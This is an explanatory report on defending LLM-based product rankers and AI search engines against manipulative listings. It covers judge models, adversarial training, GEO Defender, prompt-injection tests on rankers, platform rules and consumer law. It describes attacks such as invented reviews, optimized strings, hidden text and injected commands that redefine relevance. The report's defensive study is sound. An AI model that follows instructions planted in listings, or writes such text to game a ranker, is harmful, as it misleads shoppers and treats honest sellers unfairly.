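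| Judge | Amazon: recall | Amazon: false positives | Yelp: recall | Yelp: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Similar labelled examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

With only a plain instruction, the judge missed most of the manipulated titles. Giving it fixed rules more than doubled its recall but raised its false positive rate on Amazon to 8%. Revising the rules brought that rate back down to 3% and helped the judge catch more attacks.

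Yang and colleagues say generic marketing language in honest titles is one cause of false alarms, so in their revision prompt they tell the model to identify patterns that are common in honest titles and stop treating them as strong evidence of manipulation. One honest title in their data is for a guitar kit from the brand Best Choice Products. Nimase and colleagues' list of promotional phrases includes "best choice", so it would flag the kit because of its brand name.

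These results are encouraging for rules and examples in general, but less informative about persuasive listings. Most of the attacks did not use persuasion, and a title is too short for an argument like the one in the hose's review. The system was also trained on the same six attack methods used in the main test. It caught every example of a seventh, unfamiliar attack on product descriptions, but the published example is easy to recognize because it is full of exclamation marks and explicit commands.

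### Deception or advertising style?

The judge in SCI-Defense gave the hose's review 0 for social proof, even though the whole text is a testimonial from an invented buyer. It flagged the review for disparaging competitors and leading the reader to a verdict. If a real mechanic had tested the same hoses and written the same words, the judge would almost certainly have given the same scores, because its prompt contained no information that could distinguish the two reviews.

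This suggests that the judge detects a style of advertising and catches false claims only when they come in that style. Consistent with this, it missed most invented statistics and exaggerated specifications, which are plainer falsehoods but can mislead a shopper as badly as an invented expert.

LLMs also do badly when asked specifically to identify fake reviews. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, gave seven models 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 that ChatGPT o1 had written to imitate them. They had told o1 to use a casual tone, vary the length and include occasional spelling mistakes. The models' accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%, so none did better than chance, and on average they caught about 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 classified every review as real. The 288 human participants caught 35.8% of the fakes but wrongly suspected 34.2% of the real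 reviews, so their overall accuracy was also close to chance.

Meng and colleagues tested models from early 2025 on only 50 reviews, and they tested whether the models could tell that an AI had written a review, not whether the review was meant to influence a ranking. Still, a persuasion judge would find little to score in a short, casual fake review that doesn't attack rivals, and another model could not reliably recognize it as fake either.

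On the other reading, the judge does detect manipulation, because a listing can manipulate a ranker without containing a false claim. A ranker that puts a hose first because the text leads it through an argument is responding to something other than how well the hose fits the car. The judge also doesn't flag text just for being advertising, since it rarely flagged honest Amazon listings, which are already advertisements. It flagged only 1.7% of the rewrites that changed fluency, vocabulary or technical detail.

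European Union rules also prohibit advertisements that mislead consumers even if their facts are correct, according to a summary in *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026). *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) includes an example from sales pitches that language models wrote for a case. The original model's pitch did not mention the material. A retrained version's pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", which is vague but not clearly false. Another retrained version's pitch described the case as silicone, which the product description did not mention.

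The five-device prompt would probably give both pitches low scores for those phrases, since neither phrase puts pressure on the reader. Checking the pitches against the product description would cast doubt on the silicone claim but could do little about the vague one. The platform therefore needs facts from outside the listing to detect falsehood, while the text itself may be enough to detect persuasion.

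An experiment could separate the two readings by giving the judge four versions of the same listing: plain and true, plain and false, persuasive and true, and persuasive and false. Yu and colleagues' results already suggest that the judge usually passes plain listings, whether true or false, and flags persuasive false ones. They don't show how it treats a persuasive listing that is entirely true, such as one from a manufacturer whose hose outlasted its rivals in a fair test. The judge would probably flag this listing too, since it cannot check the test.

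A platform can reasonably use such a flag to protect its ranker, such as by ranking the product from a neutral summary of its listing. The flag is much weaker grounds for accusing a seller of fraud, which would require records that the seller doesn't control. Yu and colleagues suggest a second check that compares a listing's claims with the query and the catalogue, but they haven't built it. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need reliable proof of purchase. A shop that required such proof and kept customer testimonials out of product descriptions could reject the hose's review without judging its style.

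## Can the ranker be trained or instructed to resist manipulation?

Besides using filters and judges, a platform can try to make the ranker itself resist manipulative text, either by training it on examples or by adding instructions to its prompt. Training changes a model's weights, which a platform usually can't access if it uses a closed commercial model. It can, however, train a smaller open model to pick the candidates that the commercial model ranks. Prompts are easier to change than weights, and a platform can change them for any model.

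### How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, developers alter some training texts as an attacker would and penalize the model when the alteration works. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a cross-encoder this way in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, building it on the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. The cross-encoder scores each passage separately, and its training texts came from the web and Wikipedia, not product listings.

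The cross-encoder first has to learn ordinary ranking. Each training example has a query q, one relevant passage d⁺ and seven irrelevant passages. If s(q, d) is the score for passage d,

ranking loss = −ln( exp(s(q, d⁺)) / Σ exp(s(q, d)) )

where the sum runs over all eight passages. The loss shrinks as the relevant passage's score rises above the others.

For the adversarial part, a program alters a copy of each passage and adds a penalty if the altered copy d′ outscores its original:

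penalty = w × max(0, s(q, d′) − s(q, d))²

The weight w controls how much the penalty counts. Suppose the original scores 2.0 and w is 1. An altered copy that scores 2.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, and one that scores 3.0 adds a penalty of 1. A copy that scores 1.8 adds no penalty, because an attacker gains nothing from a lower score.

Tamber and colleagues used this penalty with three kinds of alteration. Crude edits misspell, duplicate, delete or swap words. Gradient-guided swaps use the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens expected to raise the score, much like the search used to create optimized strings. Sentence insertion adds a random, unrelated sentence.

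They also trained the model on irrelevant passages with the query pasted in, penalizing it only when the altered passage outscored the relevant one. In product search, a garden hose whose seller pasted in "PCV valve hose" could still score slightly higher than before, but the ranker would learn to keep it below a real PCV valve hose.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes no words at all. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and PGD first shifts these numbers by a small random amount. It then calculates which direction of change would increase the ranking loss most, takes one step that way, and scales the shift back if it exceeds a set limit. The model trains on both versions:

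PGD loss = ranking loss for the original embeddings + ranking loss for the shifted embeddings

The shifted embeddings usually don't match any real token, so the model learns to tolerate small changes in general instead of particular misspellings.

In paraphrase training, an LLM rewords each passage without changing its information. The loss includes the squared difference between the ranker's scores for the original and the paraphrase, which teaches the ranker to score both alike.

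### What the training achieved

The test used web-search queries with human relevance labels. For attacks that edit words, a search program changed an irrelevant passage until the passage ranked first or the program reached 512 steps. One of these attacks, natural swaps, did not appear in training. It uses a language model to suggest replacement words that fit the context. An inserted sentence succeeded if it raised the score of a highly relevant passage at all, and an inserted query succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to first place.

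The table gives the average number of steps the editing attacks needed (failed attacks count as 512 steps) and how often the insertions succeeded. Ranking quality is the average nDCG@10, a score out of 100 for how well the top ten results match human judgments, on 12 datasets of unaltered text.

| Training | Steps: crude edits | Steps: gradient-guided swaps | Steps: natural swaps | Inserted sentence succeeds | Inserted query succeeds | Ranking quality |
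|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Crude edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| Insertions | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% | 62.3 |
| All except paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

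None of the methods reduced average ranking quality, and most improved it slightly. Combined training, which used everything except paraphrases, gave the best quality and more than doubled the number of steps that crude edits and gradient-guided swaps needed.

But most of the editing attacks still succeeded eventually. Natural swaps moved an irrelevant passage to first place in 92.4% of cases against the combined model, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training. These rates are high partly because the attacker had an unusually long search. Still, natural swaps are the attack most like a seller's fluent rewriting, and no method in the table raised the number of steps they needed by more than about a third.

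Training against insertions worked far better. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score about one time in five after ordinary training, and about one time in 500 after training against insertions.

### Why protection against one attack does not stop another

Training against word swaps did not protect the model from inserted text. After training on gradient-guided swaps, 21.8% of inserted sentences still raised the passage's score, about the same as before. Training on crude edits may have made the model more vulnerable to insertions, since the rate rose to 28.9% at the weakest training strength. Training on insertions left the model slightly more vulnerable to word swaps.

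Tamber and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the training examples may explain it. Swapping a word usually makes the passage read slightly worse, so the model can learn to treat out-of-place words as a sign of manipulation. An inserted sentence is fluent and leaves the original words intact, and a pasted query contains the words that normally indicate relevance. PGD has a similar limitation because it shifts the embeddings of existing tokens and does not add new tokens.

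In reward models, which score chatbot answers, insertion training did help against crude edits too, reducing their success rate from 93.3% to 85.0%.

Paraphrase training helped little against any attack. It teaches the ranker to give texts with the same meaning equal scores, but most attacks change the meaning or add to it. The paraphrasing LLM also doesn't search for wording that raises the score, so the ranker rarely trains on the wording an attacker would choose. Paraphrasing a listing just before ranking is a different defense, because the rewrite can remove the attack.

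Training the ranker on both inserted text and word swaps came within about 0.1 percentage points of training on insertions alone when tested against inserted text, and it also made word swaps harder. A platform would therefore probably need training examples of every type of manipulation it wants to stop.

The same approach was less effective for retrieval, the step that picks candidates from a large collection. Combined training reduced the success rate of sentence insertions from 31.2% to 10.4%, but gradient-guided and natural swaps still succeeded every time.

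### From passages to product listings

A random sentence is much easier to recognize as irrelevant than the review in the hose's listing, because the review discusses fit, airflow and heat resistance, which all matter to the shopper. A ranker could learn to ignore a stray sentence about medieval history and still rank the hose higher because of the review.

Penalizing every addition that raises a listing's score would also teach the ranker to ignore useful information. If an honest seller adds the engine models that a hose fits, the listing should rise for shoppers with those engines. A shop's training data would therefore need examples of both honest improvements, which should be allowed to raise the score, and manipulative additions, which should not. The shop could generate the manipulative examples with published attacks such as CORE, but someone would still have to decide which improvements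 are honest.

Neither Tamber and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained on product listings. However, the altered texts in Li and colleagues' training data are fluent, relevant and factually accurate, which makes them closer to the manipulated listings a shop faces.

### Teaching a reranker to prefer the original

Li and colleagues designed their defense, GEO Defender, for search tools that write answers and cite web documents. Its trained reranker chooses five of ten documents, and its library of written guidance helps the LLM decide how to use those five.

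Shield Reranker is built on Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, an existing cross-encoder. Training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of added weights. Each training example contains an original document d⁺, a version dᵃ rewritten with a GEO method, and another relevant document dᵇ. The reranker should learn to favour both d⁺ and dᵇ over dᵃ.

Let c(d) be the amount by which the added weights change a document's score:

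c(d) = new score of d − original score of d

For each pair of documents,

preference loss = −ln σ( 0.1 × [c(preferred) − c(rejected)] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The paper states this loss in terms of ranking probabilities, but the terms that turn scores into probabilities cancel out when both documents belong to the same query.

If training raises the original's score by 2 points and lowers the rewrite's by 3, the difference between the changes is 5, and the loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.47. The loss depends only on changes in score, so it pushes the rewrite down relative to where the reranker placed it before training.

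The reranker could also reduce this loss by promoting one honest document far above the other. A consistency term discourages that:

consistency loss = [c(d⁺) − c(dᵇ)]²

If d⁺ gains 2 points and dᵇ gains none, the consistency loss is 4. If both gain 2 points, it is 0, and the gap between them stays as the original reranker had it. The full loss, averaged over the training examples, is

total loss = 1.10 × preference loss for d⁺ over dᵃ + 0.90 × preference loss for dᵇ over dᵃ + 0.15 × consistency loss

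The training data includes pairs with dᵇ because a model trained only to compare documents with their own rewrites might learn quirks of those pairs. The training set had only 36 rewritten documents, made by applying three rewriting methods to one document for each of 12 queries.

### Written guidance for the answering model

Some rewritten documents still reach the answering LLM, so it receives the guidance library with every query. The library describes warning signs in a source and evidence that a source is sound despite those signs. It also includes rules for borderline cases and reminders to keep enough sources to support the answer. The LLM decides whether to use each source normally, use it only as a fallback, or leave it out.

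Li and colleagues built the library from the same 36 examples without changing the LLM's weights. They started with prepared examples of good and bad source choices, then had the LLM answer training queries using the current library, without telling it which document was the rewrite. A second LLM, which was told, compared answers that avoided the rewrite with answers that relied on it or rejected honest sources. The second LLM then proposed new or revised rules, and a program checked that each change had a valid format. After four rounds, the researchers froze the library for the test.

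The next table shows how often the answers cited the rewritten document and how much they used honest sources (benign-evidence retention). The "warning" columns give results for a short, fixed instruction that the researchers tested as an alternative.

| Answering model | Rewrite cited: no defense | Warning | GEO Defender | Honest-source use: no defense | Warning | GEO Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
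| GPT-5.5 | 45.45% | 36.36% | 5.03% | 89.66% | 71.67% | 86.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.92% | 48.38% | 5.52% | 88.75% | 87.91% | 105.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.35% | 49.03% | 5.19% | 86.16% | 84.78% | 87.19% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.76% | 50.32% | 7.47% | 86.46% | 84.39% | 87.64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.14% | 50.81% | 7.79% | 87.96% | 87.80% | 103.84% |
| Average | 50.32% | 46.98% | 6.20% | 87.80% | 83.31% | 94.12% |

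GEO Defender reduced the average attack success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%, while a perplexity filter left it almost unchanged. GEO Defender also raised the average use of honest sources from 87.80% to 94.12%, but nearly all of this increase came from Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. For the other three models, the use of honest sources changed by at most three percentage points.

GPT-5.5 also compared the defended answers with answers written from the original documents. It rated about a quarter of the defended answers worse and about a quarter better, and the average difference in quality was −0.01 on a scale from −2 to 2. The defended answers that GPT-5.5 itself had written were slightly worse on average (−0.12, 95% CI −0.21 to −0.03).

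Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the defense separately with GPT-5.5. Semantic influence is rated from 0 to 100.

| Defense | Rewrite cited | Semantic influence | Honest-source use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 31.13 | 89.66% |
| Shield Reranker only | 10.06% | 6.57 | 98.79% |
| Guidance library only | 10.39% | 5.28 | 77.99% |
| Both | 5.03% | 3.13 | 86.68% |

Each part stopped more than three quarters of the citations. The reranker also increased the use of honest sources, probably because demoting a rewrite makes room for another document. The library made GPT-5.5 more cautious about sources in general. A platform that especially wants to protect honest publishers might therefore use only the reranker and accept that about one in ten rewrites still gets cited.

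### Will it work on new rewriting methods and new models?

The test included four rewriting methods that were absent from training. GEO Defender handled two of them about as well as the methods used in training. Its results on the other two varied more between models, but it still gave substantial protection.

The overall results also limit how badly it could have done on unfamiliar methods. These made up 352 of the 616 test cases, so even if they had accounted for every successful attack, their average success rate would have been only about 11%.

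The guidance also transferred between models. With Shield Reranker in place, the attack success rate stayed between 4.06% and 9.09% whenever one model used a library built for another. Claude Opus 4.8 did better with the library built for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (4.06%) than with its own (5.52%). A platform could probably change its answering model without rebuilding the library first.

Shield Reranker may partly have learned to demote text polished by a language model, because every rewrite in its training counted as an attack. If so, an honest publisher who used a language model to make a page clearer would also lose citations. The test can't rule this out, because the researchers did not apply honest rewrites to the other nine documents.

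A success rate of 6.20% is almost certainly lower than the rate at which the original documents would have been cited. In practice, GEO Defender penalizes the rewritten document instead of just cancelling its advantage, which makes it more harmful to mistake an honest rewrite for manipulation.

### Does a warning in the prompt help?

In their test of a fixed warning, Li and colleagues told the LLM to consider whether a source's presentation seems designed to influence source selection, to prefer claims that other sources support, and not to cite a page just because it is polished or comprehensive. On average, the warning reduced attack success only from 50.32% to 46.98%.

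GPT-5.5 responded most strongly to the warning, but mainly by citing less. Its citations of rewritten documents fell from 45.45% to 36.36% and its use of honest sources fell from 89.66% to 71.67%, both relative drops of 20%. The warning may have had some selective effect, since the semantic influence of the rewritten documents fell by a third. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, attack success fell by less than half a percentage point.

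The guidance library worked much better than the warning with the same model and the ordinary reranker. GPT-5.5 cited the rewritten document in 10.39% of cases with the library and 36.36% with the warning, and it used more honest sources with the library. Instructions can therefore work if they describe specific signs of manipulation and specific reasons to trust a source. The prompt with the library also laid out the documents differently and asked the LLM to decide on each one, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

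A shopping tool might respond to a warning differently from an LLM that writes answers. The LLM can be more cautious by citing fewer sources, but a ranker has to give every product a position. If the warning led it to treat all enthusiastic language as a sign of manipulation, it might simply favour sellers who write dry descriptions. Testing for this would require both honest and manipulated product listings.

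### Marking sellers' text as data

The platform can also tell the ranker which parts of the prompt come from sellers. It puts markers around each listing and instructs the ranker to treat everything between them as product information, never as a command. It has to remove any copies of the markers from sellers' text. Otherwise, a seller could end the marked section early and add a sentence that looks like it came from the platform.

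This method targets commands in listings, so it would probably do little against persuasive text inserted into them. The ranker could treat the hose's review as data, as instructed, and still take it as a good reason to choose the hose.

Li and colleagues put the documents in labelled fields when they supplied the guidance library, but they didn't test the labels separately, so their results don't show how much labelling helps.

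### Which rankers resist injected instructions?

Even without special training, rankers differ in how readily they follow a seller's instructions. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, measured this by adding commands to web passages. One command told the model to choose the passage that contained it, and another redefined relevance in that passage's favour. The models chose between two passages, picked the best of four, or put four in order. An attack succeeded if a passage the model had previously passed over became its first choice.

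The table shows attack success averaged over both commands, two positions in the passage, and tasks with two or four passages to choose from. It also gives ranking quality in a larger test with 100 candidates per query, where the researchers added commands to every irrelevant passage.

| Model | Attack success | Ranking quality without attack | Ranking quality under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 3.2% | 66.0 | 67.0 |
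| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3.3% | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.2% | 55.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.4% | 62.2 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.9% | 67.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 71.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.9% | 73.7 | 14.9 |

The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions. The two Flan-T5 models hardly responded to the commands, and their ranking quality did not fall. All the other models in the table dropped below BM25, a conventional keyword-matching method that scored 50.6. This test is a worst case, because a real seller could not insert commands into every irrelevant result.

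Flan-T5 has an encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions and a decoder that then writes the answer. The other models in the table read from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes Flan-T5 less sensitive to instructions near the end of the prompt, and that its original training, which involved filling gaps in text, may help it detect material that doesn't belong. They did not test either explanation.

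Flan-T5 may resist injected prompts because it follows instructions less readily in general. Even without an attack, it could not return a valid ordering of four passages, so the table leaves that task out. Still, Flan-T5-XL's ranking quality without an attack was only about two points below Qwen3-32B's, so its resistance came with little loss of quality in this test. Other encoder-decoder rankers are not necessarily safe. Nimase and colleagues cite earlier research in which injected prompts inflated the scores given by monoT5, which has the same basic design.

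A low attack success rate can also mean the model is failing at the task. The smallest Gemma model, Gemma-3-1B, followed the commands in only 7.3% of cases, but its ranking quality was just 23.3 even without an attack. It often failed to produce valid output, so an attack could make little difference.

Larger models were usually more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The attacks reduced ranking quality by 26.7 points for Gemma-3-4B and by 56.3 points for Gemma-3-12B. The pattern was less consistent in the Qwen family, where the smallest model followed one command in nearly 100% of choices between two passages. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, was about as vulnerable as Qwen3-32B.

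Size did not have the same effect when Tamber and colleagues compared three related reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was the hardest to fool with word edits. Both comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, so a platform would need to test newer ones itself.

Asking the ranker for a whole ordered list does not reliably prevent manipulation. When a command at the end of a passage redefined relevance, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.3-70B ranked that passage first in more than 99% of four-passage lists. The small Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 18%.

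### A cross-encoder rewards different edits

Unlike Yin and colleagues, Nimase and colleagues tested rankers that score each text separately. They gave the same edited descriptions, mostly of products, to several LLM rankers and to a cross-encoder called BGE. The table shows the average normalized rank gain.

| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o mini | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
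| Trial-and-error search | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.177 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| Added citations | 0.098 | 0.172 | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.149 | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| Added summary for an LLM reader | 0.079 | 0.146 | 0.079 | 0.288 |
| Persuasive text written in one attempt | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
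| Optimized string with a fluency term | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.115 |

Quotations, citations and statistics raised the product's rank with every LLM ranker, but with the cross-encoder they had little effect or lowered it. A summary written for an LLM reader had by far its largest effect on the cross-encoder, probably because it repeats the product type and so matches the query more closely. The optimized strings may also match the query more closely, since some of them repeat product words.

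The edits that worked best were largely the same across the LLM rankers, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Correlations between the LLM rankers and the cross-encoder were only 0.17 to 0.59. Replacing an LLM ranker with a cross-encoder would therefore change which edits work best, but manipulation would still work. For instance, trial-and-error search raised products' rankings with both kinds of ranker, even though the attacker had tuned its text only against Llama.

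A platform could run both rankers and check listings that one places much higher than the other. This check might catch added quotations, but it would probably miss Content Improvement, because its gains on Llama and the cross-encoder were almost equal. Nimase and colleagues did not test combining the rankers this way.

The choice of LLM also makes a large difference. Content Improvement gained 3.4 times as much on Mistral-7B as on GPT-4o mini, and no edit in the comparison gained more than 0.099 on GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini is still far from safe, since Yu and colleagues manipulated it with CORE.

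## What do platforms forbid, and what do the rules achieve?

Platform rules penalize sellers who are caught trying to manipulate rankings, while filters, rewriting and more robust rankers act on the product text or the model that reads it.

### How a ban deters sellers

Suppose a manipulated listing earns its seller an extra profit g if nobody catches it. If the platform catches the seller, that profit disappears and the seller also suffers a loss L, such as the sales missed while an account is suspended. If p is the probability of getting caught, manipulation pays only when

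(1 − p) × g > p × L

To deter a seller, the penalty has to be at least (1 − p)/p times the gain from manipulation, where p is the share of manipulation the platform catches. A platform that catches half of all manipulation needs a penalty as large as the gain, and one that catches a tenth needs a penalty nine times as large.

The penalty needed to deter manipulation varies widely across the detection rates that Yu and colleagues measured for SCI-Defense. The system flagged 96.2% of CORE's invented reviews, so if every flag led to a penalty, a loss of about 4% of the gain would be enough to deter them. It flagged only 2.7% of the rewrites with added statistics, so the penalty for those would have to be 36 times the gain. When the detector is weak, a ban deters manipulation only if the penalty is very severe, and severe penalties are hard to justify when the detector also flags honest sellers.

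The platform also has to connect the text to a seller who has something to lose. If it detects 90% of manipulated listings but can penalize the responsible seller in only a third of those cases, p is 0.3 and the penalty has to be 2.3 times the gain to deter manipulation. An established brand risks years of accumulated sales and reviews, but a seller who opens a new account for each attempt risks very little. For that seller, L is close to zero and even good detection is not a deterrent.

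Responsibility is easiest to establish for a product description, because the seller controls it. Anyone could have written a customer review, so if a shop punished every product that a fake review praises, a rival could post one to get the seller punished. *Customer product reviews policies*, an unofficial copy of Amazon's rules, prohibits sellers, including their employees and outside partners, from using a customer account to review their own product or a competitor's. To enforce this rule, the shop still has to find out who was behind the account.

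### What Google and Bing prohibit

Google defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems, and the definition now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google added this wording on May 15, 2026 and called it a clarification (*Latest documentation updates*). *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a BBC investigation had found that misleading web pages could influence Google's AI Overviews (the written answers in its search results) and other chatbots. Google says it enforced the same rules before it changed the text.

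Several of the more specific clauses apply to manipulations that researchers have tested. Google prohibits hidden text, including white text on a white background, text placed off-screen and text with a font size of zero. It allows text that only screen readers can access if the text is there to help the people who use them. Its ban on keyword stuffing covers words repeated so often that they sound unnatural. Its clause on scams prohibits intentionally displaying false information about a business or service.

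Another clause prohibits automated queries, including those that check how a page ranks. An attacker who improves a text by trial and error needs many such queries, so enforcing this clause could hinder an attack before any manipulated text goes online. Enforcement wouldn't stop an attacker from refining texts on a different model, as Pfrommer and colleagues did before trying theirs on Perplexity.

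Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google relies on automated detection and sometimes has a person review a site, which can lead to a penalty called a manual action. Since April 14, 2026, Google may also base a manual action on spam reports from the public. Competitors have reason to file these reports and know the products, so they may notice false claims that software misses, but they also have reason to report honest rivals. A site that removes the offending text may have to wait to regain its position, because Google says its automated systems learn over a period of months.

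Microsoft had already added a rule against prompt injection (planting instructions for a model in text it reads) to its Bing Webmaster Guidelines in July 2024. The clause, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024), told site owners not to add content that attempts prompt injection against the models Bing uses. The stated penalty was demotion or removal from the search results.

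In February 2026, Microsoft rewrote the Bing Webmaster Guidelines to cover its Copilot assistant as well as Bing. According to Search Engine Journal, the guidelines now have a full section on prompt injection, and the section on keyword stuffing also covers "artificially engineered language", including content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) quotes the penalties from the new introduction: lower visibility in Bing, less chance of being used as a source for AI answers, or removal from the index.

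### Is visible persuasion against the rules?

Read literally, the new clauses at Google and Bing could cover any text written to get a product recommended by an AI system, but neither company seems to intend that. Google published a guide to optimizing websites for its AI features on the same day it added its clause, and Google (2026) lists tips on shopping content among the guide's topics. The Bing guidelines mention GEO by name and, as Search Engine Journal reports, recommend stating facts directly and putting essential information near the top of the page. Sellers can follow all this advice to rank higher without breaking any rules.

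An instruction to the model or a block of invisible text is clearly manipulation, but a fluent sales argument that shoppers can read is harder to classify. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a website that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones. A model is likely to recommend it to someone who asks for the best and cheapest smartphone, even if the claim is false. But matching a page's wording to what people search for is also accepted search optimization, so a platform might have to check whether the claim is true to distinguish manipulation from legitimate optimization.

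Li and colleagues hold that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. If so, a ban on manipulation depends on intent, and a detector that sees only the text can't apply it reliably. Platforms can more easily enforce rules about what is visible in the listing.

### What Amazon and OpenAI ask of sellers

Amazon's *Product detail page rules*, in a copy from March 2025, has a rule of this kind, which prohibits reviews, quotes and testimonials in a product's title, description, bullet points and images. CORE appends its invented reviews to the description, so the review in the hose's listing breaks this rule whether or not the buyer exists. To enforce the rule, a moderator or a language model only has to recognize that a passage recounts a customer's experience, though none of the studies described so far has tested how well that works.

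Amazon also prohibits HTML and other code on product pages, except for line breaks in descriptions, so sellers have few places to hide text. Neither rule covers an invented test result or a chain of reasoning that ends with the seller's product, because these are not testimonials and need no code.

A seller could respond by moving the testimonial to the customer reviews, where real testimonials belong. Amazon's *About Promotional Content* restricts promotion in reviews and in the questions and answers on a product page. People who promote a product elsewhere on the site must disclose a financial or close personal connection unless it is obvious from the context. Once the testimonial is in the reviews, the platform has to tell real customers from invented ones. In Meng and colleagues' test, neither people nor language models did this well from text alone.

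OpenAI lets merchants submit products to ChatGPT's shopping features in a structured file called a feed, and requires the feed's description field to contain a "factual product description". This rule goes further than Amazon's by excluding invented statistics, but it may not exclude true statements that a seller chose for their effect. For example, a seller with the right return figures could defend "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", one of the sentences that Buecheler and colleagues tested, as a fact.

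OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* makes merchants responsible for the content they submit and for what their agents do. A merchant who hires an agency to write persuasive listings therefore can't shift the blame to the agency, which makes it easier to decide whom to penalize. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated on September 29, 2026, also let the company remove listings or restrict merchants for any reason, so it doesn't have to prove that a text was manipulative before acting. But honest sellers can learn little from such a broad rule about which wording is safe.

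Once a shopper has picked a product, ChatGPT may show several merchants that sell it. OpenAI says their order depends on factors including availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. A merchant can't improve most of these by writing better descriptions. But these factors apply only to the choice of merchant, and the product's description can still matter earlier, when the shopper is choosing a product.

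### Does the law cover a testimonial written for a model?

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It prohibits businesses from creating testimonials that falsely present the person as real or as having used the product, and businesses that knowingly violate it can face civil penalties. The rule defines a consumer testimonial as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects a customer's opinions or experience.

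The hose's review would probably meet that definition, because shoppers can read it in the description and it is written as the account of someone who tried several hoses. The seller may have written it only to influence a ranker, but the definition depends on what consumers would believe, not on the intended reader. A testimonial hidden from shoppers is a less certain case. Shoppers never see it, so it misleads them only through the ranking it produces, and the definition doesn't describe that kind of deception.

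This rule does not cover text that argues for a product without inventing a customer, though false statements in that text could still break the general US ban on deceptive advertising. A regulator's fine can far exceed what a seller loses when a listing drops to tenth place, but regulators investigate few cases, so p is small.

Search engines have started to copy this part of the law into their own rules. On July 24, 2026, Google added a guideline on fake reviews and undisclosed review incentives to its documentation on review snippets, the short review extracts shown in search results.

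### Does older search spam reach LLM search engines?

Google banned cloaking, keyword stuffing and link schemes long before it added its clause on AI answers. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether pages that use such techniques get into the LLM-written answers of nine working systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Five of the nine were open-source programs that the researchers ran themselves.

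The researchers first searched Google for 11,800 terms, some related to illegal goods and others taken from lists of trending searches, and saved the top 50 results for each. Classifiers then picked out pages that used one of five techniques. Some pages mixed copied, legitimate text with illicit promotion, which the researchers call semantic confusion. Others redirected visitors from a trusted site, showed search engines different content from what visitors saw (cloaking), stuffed the page with popular search terms, or belonged to a network of sites that link to one another. The test set contained 200 pages of each type, each paired with the search term that led to it.

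All 1,000 pages had reached Google's top 50, although Google prohibits most of these techniques by name, so some violations get past both the prohibition and Google's large detection system. The sample can't be used to estimate how often enforcement fails, because the researchers collected only pages that had got through.

The researchers submitted each search term to each system three times and recorded where the spam page dropped out. On average, the systems did not search the web for 15.7% of the terms. When they did search, the spam page was missing from the retrieved results in 98.2% of cases. Of the spam pages retrieved, 85.2% were not among the sources for the final answer. At these rates, about 843 of 1,000 attempts would lead to a web search, the spam page would be retrieved in 15, and it would be used as a source in two, which gives an overall blocking rate of 99.78%.

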